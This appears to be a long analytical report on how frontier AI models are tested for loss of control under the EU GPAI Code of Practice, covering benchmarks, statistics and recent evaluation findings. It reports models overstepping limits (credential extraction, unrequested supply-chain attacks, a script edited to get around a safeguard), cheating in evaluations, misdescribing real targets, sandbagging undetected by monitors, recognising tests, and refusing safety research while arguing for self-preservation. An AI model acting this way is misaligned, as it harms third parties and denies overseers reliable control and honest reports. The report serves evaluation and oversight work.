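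Several of the fourteen capabilities concern human oversight, including the abilities to evade it, deceive people, operate autonomously, self-replicate and automate AI research. One entry, "self-reasoning", covers a model's ability to reason about itself and detect whether it is being evaluated.

The Code treats the entries in these lists as potential sources of risk, which providers use when they identify and analyse risks. It doesn't forbid providers from releasing a model with one of the listed propensities or require a separate test for each one. A misaligned model can pass the assessment if it is too weak to do serious harm or if the safeguards around it are strong enough. The duty to evaluate is also flexible, because Measure 3.2 refers to the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". (Affordances are what a model's surroundings let it do, for example through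 tools and permissions.) Read literally, "and/or" would let a provider test capabilities alone, and a regulator would have to argue against that reading. It is hard to defend for a highly capable model, since the Code also requires evaluations to be appropriate for the risk and says its text should be interpreted in light of its purpose.

A test of alignment with human intent also needs a statement of what the humans intended. Under Measure 7.1, the provider's report to the AI Office must specify how the provider intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank them when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user writes anything). An assessor can compare the model's behaviour with this specification. But because the provider writes the specification, a model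 can match it and still behave in ways that other people object to.

The Code also says providers must protect their models against insiders, and its glossary counts AI models among them, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A provider's security plan therefore has to consider that a model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage.

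### What Appendix 3 demands of a test

Measure 3.2 accepts many kinds of test, including question sets and simulations. It also accepts human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, and model organisms, models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it. Appendix 3 sets the quality standard, and Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

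Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself. A tester who runs five trials of the coding agent and sees no tampering has learned little, because an agent that tampers in 10% of trials will show none in five independent trials 59% of the time. With fifty trials, the figure falls to about 0.5%. The Code mentions sample size as one way to show internal validity, along with keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating tests under varied conditions and reading through what the model did. It doesn't set a minimum number of trials.

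External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real one. For the coding agent, a simulated repository may be much smaller than the company's, and the monitoring software may be easier to spot. Listing these differences is useful, but it doesn't show how the agent would behave without them.

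Reproducibility means that someone else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Outside researchers can demonstrate this by repeating the test, or the provider can give the AI Office enough material to repeat it. A reproducible test can still be a bad one, because if the model recognises the simulation every time, everyone who repeats the test will get the same misleading result.

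Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. Testers must use methods that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test, including sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). They might give the model more computing time or better tools, rewrite the instructions, or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). At a minimum, providers must match what the misuse actors in their risk scenarios could get out of the model, and test it with tools and software equivalent to those they expect people to use with it.

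Matching misuse actors works well for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because testers can ask what a skilled group could achieve with the model. In many loss-of-control scenarios, nobody is misusing the model, so testers can only match the expected conditions of use. Those conditions can also be demanding if the company plans to let agents work for days with wide permissions.

Elicitation also means something different for propensities than for abilities, and the Code doesn't resolve this difficulty. Fine-tuning a model until it solves a problem shows that the model could be brought to do it, but testers who fine-tune a model until it lies may have created the tendency rather than uncovered it. The result still helps show what an attacker could do with the model, but it is poor evidence about the model that customers will use.

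Appendix 3.3 requires tests of the safeguards, and the more the provider relies on a safeguard, the more thorough these tests must be. The provider has to examine whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective. Testers must also attack it, for example by jailbreaking the model (writing prompts that get past its restrictions) or by fine-tuning the model to remove those restrictions. For the coding agent, the company would need to test the monitoring as well as the agent. The attacks the Code names are carried out by people, but its wording also covers safeguards that have been "subverted", which could include subversion by the model itself.

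The provider must report the results to the AI Office, explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Random sampling makes it harder for the provider to show only the best examples. The provider must also hand over any individual run that materially informs the understanding of a risk. This matters because five random samples would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs.

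### What "state of the art" means

Measures 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 require evaluations, risk models and risk estimates that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time.

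The regulated companies therefore help to set the baseline against which the Commission judges them. If they all accept weak tests of collusion as best practice, a slightly better test might count as state of the art. The definition can also work against them. A leading method becomes best practice once every provider has adopted it, and the state of the art is by definition beyond best practice, so a company that meets the standard could fall behind within months without changing anything.

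The Code names no benchmark and no body that keeps a list of accepted methods. One provider might look for deception by reading the reasoning its model writes before answering, while a competitor also analyses the model's internal activations. The Code gives no way to tell whether reading the reasoning is still enough. Providers must record why they consider a method state of the art and show the AI Office their justification on request. This resembles the recorded thresholds that Paul and Nandy propose for Article 15, but here the provider justifies a method and need not set a number.

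The vagueness is justified because a list of approved tests from July 2025 would have become outdated quickly, and providers could have trained their models to do well on it. The chairs expected the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the field developed.

The Code is more precise about security. Its glossary describes the outside attackers that providers must consider as roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A security team can work out whether its defences would withstand such a group. The Code has no equivalent for loss of control, such as how capable a model the monitoring should withstand or how rare sabotage must be. Perhaps nobody knows enough yet to choose those figures, but without them two companies could run very different tests for loss of control and both plausibly claim to comply.

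### The exemption for similar models

To avoid repeating every test for each minor release, Appendix 2 lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. The provider compares the models one risk at a time, so a new model may qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for loss of control. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and the provider may also be exempt from some duties to update and publish its reports.

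The reference model must have gone through the full assessment that the Code now requires, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, unless it was on the market before the chapter was published. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario. None of the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks may exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error. And the provider must know of no difference between the models, such as in architecture or propensities, that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

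Suppose the reference model scores 62, 48 and 71 on three benchmarks of autonomous work, and the new model scores 61, 47 and 73. The third score is two points too high. The provider could argue that two points are within a negligible margin of error, or it could rely on another clause that lets it disregard minor gains in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. The Code doesn't set numerical thresholds for "negligible", "minor" or "material".

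The rule on scores makes sense only if a higher score means more danger. That is usually true of hacking benchmarks, but on an honesty benchmark a lower score is more worrying. Read literally, the rule would be satisfied by a new model less honest than the reference model. Capability benchmarks also can't show whether a change in training has made a model more inclined to deceive. The condition on differences is meant to catch this, but it depends on what the provider knows or could foresee, and a provider that uses the exemption has run fewer tests to learn from. The Code does require a wide safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what the provider knows about the reference model. For loss of control, a cautious provider would run some propensity tests before claiming the exemption.

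### Who signed, and how their policies compare

A copy of the Commission's page from 9 September 2026 lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. It announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to *AI Act* by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also absent.

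Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Other providers have to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance under Article 55(2), and must persuade the Commission that their methods are good enough without an agreed list of measures to point to.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers' safety policies with the Code's measures on reducing risk. Its table lists published frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A company can have a policy on the Code's subjects without accepting the Code. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions are from May and April 2025, before the final Code came out. Meta's is from 14 July 2025, four days after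 the Code's publication and four days before Meta refused to sign it. The comparison covers companies' written promises, which are weaker evidence than records of the tests they ran.

Some documents now follow the Code more closely. In August 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published example wording for a company framework, with parts on elicitation, rigorous evaluations and similarly safe models. METR notes that the wording doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported OpenAI's own account of how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the Code.

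Signatories also discuss the Code's meaning in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how data on actual use could feed into risk assessments under Measure 3.5. CADE notes in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* that such data could complement providers' pre-release tests. This could be valuable for alignment because a rare tendency may appear only after millions of conversations.

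The meeting also dealt with marginal-risk clauses, which typically let a company accept a risk because other companies' comparable models already pose it. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office would allow such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements on evidence and procedure. Otherwise, one careless release could lower the standard for every company.

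### What the Commission has done with its powers

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two amounts. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

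The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

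Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Office can easily see from outside when a summary is missing, but it has to ask about safety tests before it can judge them.

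The Office can start by requesting information from providers, who risk fines if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers aren't enough to determine whether a provider complies, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers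 it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. The Commission could use these environments to check whether a provider's results hold under different conditions. It would still have to decide which results show a breach of Article 55, because the Code lets providers set the limits.

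The Office now also takes anonymous reports from engineers, contractors and other insiders, and complaints from companies that build on another firm's model and suspect its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. Insider reports may matter most for alignment, because customers can't see whether a provider left an embarrassing test out of its report. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year.

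The European Commission is still working out what parts of the Code mean. On 28 October 2026, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which deals with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The analysis includes a detailed checklist for assigning those responsibilities.

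## Which alignment tests exist and what their results show

The Code leaves the choice of tests to the provider. Public benchmarks are the easiest to use, because anyone can download the questions and run a model on them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU's list of capabilities and propensities and found that the benchmarks barely cover loss of control.

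### What popular benchmarks cover

The researchers read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies use. They picked five whose questions might be relevant to the Code, leaving out tests of pure coding or mathematics, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together, the six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. More than half come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

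Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, classified the questions by which of thirteen capabilities and nine propensities they test. The final Code lists one more of each. As a check, human experts labelled 597 questions. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

| Entry in the EU list | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
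|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.16% |
| Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance or power-seeking | 15 | 0.10% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 | 0% |
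| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can count under several entries. They are also averages across benchmarks, so TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, has as much weight as MMLU, with 115,700.

The benchmarks cover these risks less well than the large numbers in the table suggest. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, and Prandi and colleagues count any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although the model may simply not know the answer. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment ask about ethical theories, which tests a model's knowledge rather than its behavior. For example, a model that can explain Kant's view of lying may still lie. These 813 questions make up nearly all of the 844 that the researchers assign to loss of control.

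*Bench-2-CoP* covers six public benchmarks and leaves out the tests that companies and institutes build themselves, so it doesn't show that nobody tests whether models evade oversight or copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced RepliBench, a benchmark of self-replication, in spring 2025, before *Bench-2-CoP* appeared. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research run confidential tests for companies, but they reply that these tests are not part of any standardised public record, which supports their point about compliance.

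That reply applies more to the public than to the regulator, because a provider that follows the Code sends its evidence to the AI Office. Its public model cards may reflect that evidence poorly.

The result also depends on which benchmarks and which list of risks the researchers choose. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines AIR 2024, a benchmark meant to follow regulatory requirements more closely. Its developers compared three earlier benchmarks with their own detailed list of risks, and the best of the three covered 71% of it. But a benchmark can cover a risk without measuring it usefully, and AIR 2024 includes no explanation of how its scores translate into risk once people are using the model.

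### What researchers have added since

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., September 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index. The index groups 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks, including loss of control, and scores 18 models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

The researchers score a model's answers to four variations of each question, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and to a longer version that places the request in a simulated job with documents and some pressure. They exclude its answers to the original questions because it may have seen those questions in training. The dashboard can show either the average or the worst case, which uses the lowest score for each item. The models' scores are 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case. Claude Sonnet 5 falls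 from 88 to 73, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, falls from 72 to 36.

Some of this fall would occur even if wording had no effect. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time, whatever the wording. Its average score is 90%, but the chance that all five versions of an item get a safe answer is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its worst-case score would be 31 points lower. The worst-case score is still useful because an attacker can also try five times, but a large gap between it and the average doesn't prove that a model is sensitive to phrasing.

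The index still has the least data on loss of control. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, graded the answers that had no fixed solution. They both scored 12,039 answers, only 550 of which concerned loss of control. Human raters checked a sample and agreed with the graders about as often as with each other, but the sample included just five answers on loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI also have the two highest overall scores. Those scores may be deserved, but graders from other companies would make them more credible. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance.

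*Boiling the Frog* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that spreads each test over several turns of a conversation. Its loss-of-control scenarios follow the Code. The paper reports that attacks succeeded in 94.0% of these scenarios and calls this a measured deficit against the Code. A high attack success rate gives the AI Office good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't establish a breach, because the Code has no pass mark for such a test and compliance also depends on the provider's safeguards and risk assessment.

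### Simulated workplaces

Many alignment tests give the model a task and record what it does, because exam questions reveal little about how an agent behaves when it has passwords, permissions and several hours to work. The simplest of these tests simulate ordinary work and count how often the model does something its operator would object to.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated the use of its coding agent, Codex. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73, but Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one of Astra's flagged cases, the model changed a script to get around a safeguard. In another, it read Slack messages using a credential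 it had extracted.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulated browsing and office work, the new model was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that serious flags became rarer while the two milder grades stayed almost as common. The post argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without curing the underlying misalignment, and that the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. But OpenAI may have concentrated on the most harmful behaviour, or the milder flags may include many actions that few users mind. Flag counts can't show whether training removed a cause or only suppressed its worst effects, because either could halve the serious flags.

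On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI updated the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now states that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Tests of staying within scope

In a scope-violation test, the model gets a task with limits, and the evaluators record whether it exceeds them. Security work suits this kind of test because professional penetration testers also agree in advance which systems they may attack.

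On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from a test of whether three OpenAI models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims by tampering with software they rely on. It gave the models a security task in a simulation. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI explicitly limited the task to named local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

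AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so the percentages describe what the model tends to do rather than what a customer would see from the finished product. Both matter for an assessment under the Code, because a provider that relies on the classifiers has to know how often they would be needed.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person would presumably have said no, so the 29.2% figure may be too high for supervised work. It is less likely to be too high for agents that companies leave running overnight.

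Astra looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's simulations but much more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be right, because most coding tasks give an agent no reason to attack anyone, while in a hard security challenge an attack may look like a way forward. A company that ran only simulations of everyday coding could truthfully report an improvement and miss the attacks. AISI's figure also varies with the set-up. The forum post on Astra cites a different AISI figure, up to 12%, for tests where it was unclear whether the internet was in scope.

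AISI has found milder violations in every model it tested. In July 2026 it reported how often models "cheated" in its cyber evaluations, for example by attacking the test's infrastructure or looking up answers online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not clearly cheat more. AISI thinks training methods, including alignment training, explain much of the difference between models. Cheating also distorts capability tests, because a model that looks up the answer seems more skilled than it is.

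Some of this behaviour has reached real people. The nineteen unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier came from a single security challenge that UK AISI ran 122 times in July. The institute attributes seventeen of those actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Its *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that the model had wrongly described its real targets as simulated parts of the test.

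Results like these also become outdated quickly. AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That test measured the model's ability to attack. Neither it nor the earlier model's 29.2% result shows how often GPT-6.2 Astra attacks without being asked.

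### Sabotage and deception

Sabotage means doing a task badly on purpose while appearing to help. It is harder to detect than a scope violation because the only evidence may be slightly worse work.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and worked on changing, improving or monitoring an AI model. AISI chose this role because a model that sabotaged safety research could make later models more dangerous.

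The researchers built their scenarios from four parts:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing self-preservation in models or improving their mathematics
- the activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
- whether the model would be helping to change itself or a different model
- whether it worked alone or with a user

They could change one part and leave the rest alone to see what a behaviour depends on, which a single dramatic scenario can't show.

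There was no confirmed sabotage. A language model graded the conversations and flagged a small share of them. People read a sample of the flagged conversations and found that all were false alarms. In most of these, the tested model had taken a second-best approach for sensible reasons.

Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, and their responses sometimes included the argument that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances or that a model shouldn't be involved in its own training. GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, while whether the model was changing itself made no difference to the overall refusal rate. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused a researcher's request to help format the study's scenario descriptions, stating that it didn't want to assist with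 research involving deception.

An open refusal is far less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher notices and can give the work to someone else. It is still awkward for a company that uses models to correct its models.

Souly and colleagues say their study gives some evidence that these four models did not tend to sabotage safety research. They add that they tested a limited set of situations, and that a model might sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught. All four models date from 2025, so the result can't be applied to current ones.

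Other tests look for deception directly. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a consultancy's summary of the published results, reports that Apollo Research found Astra falsified data much less often than Sol. It also reports that, under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. Although the second finding shows a capability rather than a propensity like the first, it makes the lower falsification rate harder to interpret, because testers can count only the falsifications they notice.

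### Automated behavioural audits

Writing hundreds of long conversations by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use one language model to test another. Souly and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool for this purpose. A model called the evaluator receives a description of the scenario, plays the user and simulates the software tools' responses. If the tested model refuses or responds as if it might be in a test, the evaluator can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

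This makes large and varied tests practical, but the evaluator's own behavior can affect the results. In the standard version of Petri, it sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or behaved unlike any real user. The AISI team therefore built a version that copies the tools and behavior of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Sonnet 4.5 compared conversations from the two versions, it judged AISI's less like a test 74% of the time.

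The refusal rate in an automated audit also depends partly on the evaluator's instructions. AISI's version had told the evaluator to find misalignment, and the evaluator sometimes turned harmless tasks into questionable ones. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching the model to solve students' homework for them, which the tested models sometimes refused. When the researchers removed the instruction to find misalignment, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and Opus 4.5 slightly more often.

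When an evaluator can go back in a conversation and try again, the refusal rate depends on which branches are counted. If a model refuses three times and complies on the fourth attempt, the refusal rate for that run is 0% if testers count only the last branch, 100% if they count a refusal on any branch, and 75% if they average across branches. Souly and colleagues report the three measures separately. For a legal claim that something doesn't happen, counting any branch is the safest choice, because the last branch leaves out earlier failures that the evaluator backed out of.

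### A worked example

None of these tests was written for a particular entry in the EU list. The following invented example specifies a test for one entry, "harmful resistance to goal modification", using the coding agent from the earlier sections and scenarios from the AISI study. The numbers are illustrative, and no regulator has set them.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | When authorised staff use this version of the agent, with its normal tools and instructions, to help change a model's goals, it secretly obstructs the change in fewer than 1% of runs |
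| Situations | Three tasks (writing training data, summarising results, choosing a monitor), each with the agent changing itself or another model, and working alone or with a user. This gives 12 situations, with 25 runs of each |
| Comparison | 100 runs of the same tasks with a neutral aim, such as better mathematics |
| Scoring | Each run counts as proper work, open refusal, secret obstruction or unclear |
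| Pass rule | No secret obstruction in 300 runs. Any case that two human reviewers can't resolve counts as obstruction |

The comparison runs help to separate sabotage from incompetence. If the agent writes poor training data in 4% of the neutral runs, a similar share in the other runs is probably due to incompetence. If the share rises to 15% when the data would change the agent's own goals, the reviewers have reason to investigate possible sabotage.

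The hardest decision is how to score open refusals. The example records them but doesn't count them as failures. Any refusal arguably resists modification, but the entry covers only *harmful* resistance, and staff can see a refusal and work around it. However, an agent that refused 60% of such requests would still pass, and few people would say that its owners could reliably modify it with its help. A careful provider would set a second limit for refusals.

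Reviewers would need to check what happened in a test before they label the result. In the AISI study, models that worked alone often reported a task as finished without having attempted it. The researchers' system kept prompting them to continue until they used the reporting tool, which was their only way to stop. A false report like this looks like deception, but "open refusal" is the better label if the model had already explained that it would not do the work.

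A language model could do the first round of grading, and people could then read every run it flags and a random sample of the rest. The AISI reviewers dealt with false alarms, which take time to check but do no other damage. A missed failure is worse because it turns a fail into a pass, and nobody reads the run unless it is in the random sample.

The pass rule has to be fixed before the first run. It should also prevent the company from retesting the same version until it gets a set of 300 runs with no failures. If an agent fails once in 100 runs on average, the chance of such a set is about 5%, so twenty attempts would produce at least one more often than not.

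### How much a clean result proves

The number 300 comes from a simple calculation. If the agent obstructs changes at a true rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no obstruction in *n* runs is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The testers look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

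*p ≈ 3/n*

With 300 runs and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much the agent is used. A company whose agents handle 10,000 such tasks a day could have up to 100 acts of sabotage daily and still satisfy the claim. The company would need about 300,000 clean runs to support a bound of 1 in 100,000. Astra received 34 serious flags in OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks. If it had received none, those tasks would have given a bound of about 1 in 18,000.

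Good models can also fail under the rule. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a tenth of the failure rate the claim allows, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. The provider could allow one failure and still support the 1% claim, but would then need about 475 runs.

Small tests can also make two models look more different than they are. Help Net Security's percentages for the supply-chain attacks are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. GPT-5.5 made no such attacks, but if AISI also ran it 48 times, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, roughly the rate AISI found for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jump to 29.2% is too large to be explained by the small number of runs.

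Imperfect grading weakens the bound further. If the graders catch only 80% of failures, the bound becomes 3/(0.8 × *n*), so 300 runs with no detected failures give a limit of 1.25%. To use this correction, the testers need to know what share of failures the graders miss, which they could estimate by planting runs with known sabotage and counting how many the graders catch.

A bigger difficulty is that the runs are probably not independent. The example has 300 runs but only 12 situations, and an agent that behaves well in a situation once will probably do so the other 24 times. If the situation alone decides the outcome, the test amounts to 12 observations. Even if the testers had drawn those 12 at random from all the situations the agent might meet, the upper bound on the share in which it fails would be about 22%. Running 300 different situations once each is therefore better than repeating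 a few, although it takes more work to write and check them.

The bound also holds only for situations like those tested. In the tests, the company's agent wrote data, summarised results and chose monitors. If the company later lets the agent start training runs by itself, the 300 clean runs don't bound how often it would interfere with that training.

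## What behavioural tests cannot show about a model's aims

The 300 clean runs in the worked example put an upper bound on how often the coding agent obstructs changes to its goals in situations like those tested. A regulator may also want to know whether the agent has a hidden aim that it would act on elsewhere. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can't determine this, however carefully people run them, because a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that lacks it.

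Suppose one version of the agent doesn't resist retraining at all, and another would obstruct it, but only when confident that nobody was checking. If the second version never becomes that confident during a test, both produce 300 clean transcripts, and nobody can tell from the transcripts which version is which. "This model has no hidden aim" is an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks some property.

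### How far clean runs lower the suspicion

Strictly, the argument applies only to a model that never slips. A model that hides its aim imperfectly will sometimes give itself away, so clean runs do count for something. Suppose an assessor believes before testing that there is a 10% chance that the agent conceals an aim. If a concealing agent slips in a share *s* of test runs, and an agent without the aim never appears to, then after *n* independent clean runs Bayes' rule puts the chance of a concealed aim at

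*0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ / [0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ + 0.9]*

| Slip rate in tests | After 100 clean runs | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 3.9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is concealing something. If a concealing model would reveal itself in 1% of test runs, 100 clean runs lower that suspicion to about 4%. If its slip rate is 0.01%, they lower it only to 9.9%. The starting figure of 10% is invented, but the slip rate is the bigger problem, because testers can't measure it without models they already know are concealing something.

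*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a general version of this result. Suppose a model behaves unsafely only in contexts that rarely come up in testing. If the number of tests multiplied by the chance of meeting such a context in each test is small, no analysis of the outputs can remove the uncertainty, even if the testers choose each question in light of earlier answers. In the example with 100 runs and a slip rate of 0.01%, the product is 0.01.

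Repeating a test more times does not help if the model behaves well whenever it recognises the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this and gives a working example, a version of Llama 3 that checks for explicit signs of an evaluation. This model was indistinguishable from an aligned model in standard tests but followed a different policy outside them. The example shows that such a model can exist, but it is little evidence that ordinary training produces one.

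Google DeepMind met the same difficulty when it argued in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the evidence didn't justify the strong form of this conclusion. DeepMind had inferred from test results that the model lacked stealth and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances). But a model with even modest strategic awareness would have had both the means and a reason to do badly on those tests, so the argument was circular. The reviewers also thought that the eleven situational awareness tests amounted to about three distinct ones. They add that safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems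 that could cause severe harm. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion clean runs.

### Models that recognise tests

In March 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 handled BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. The model noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed that they came from this benchmark, and found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and similar cases of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

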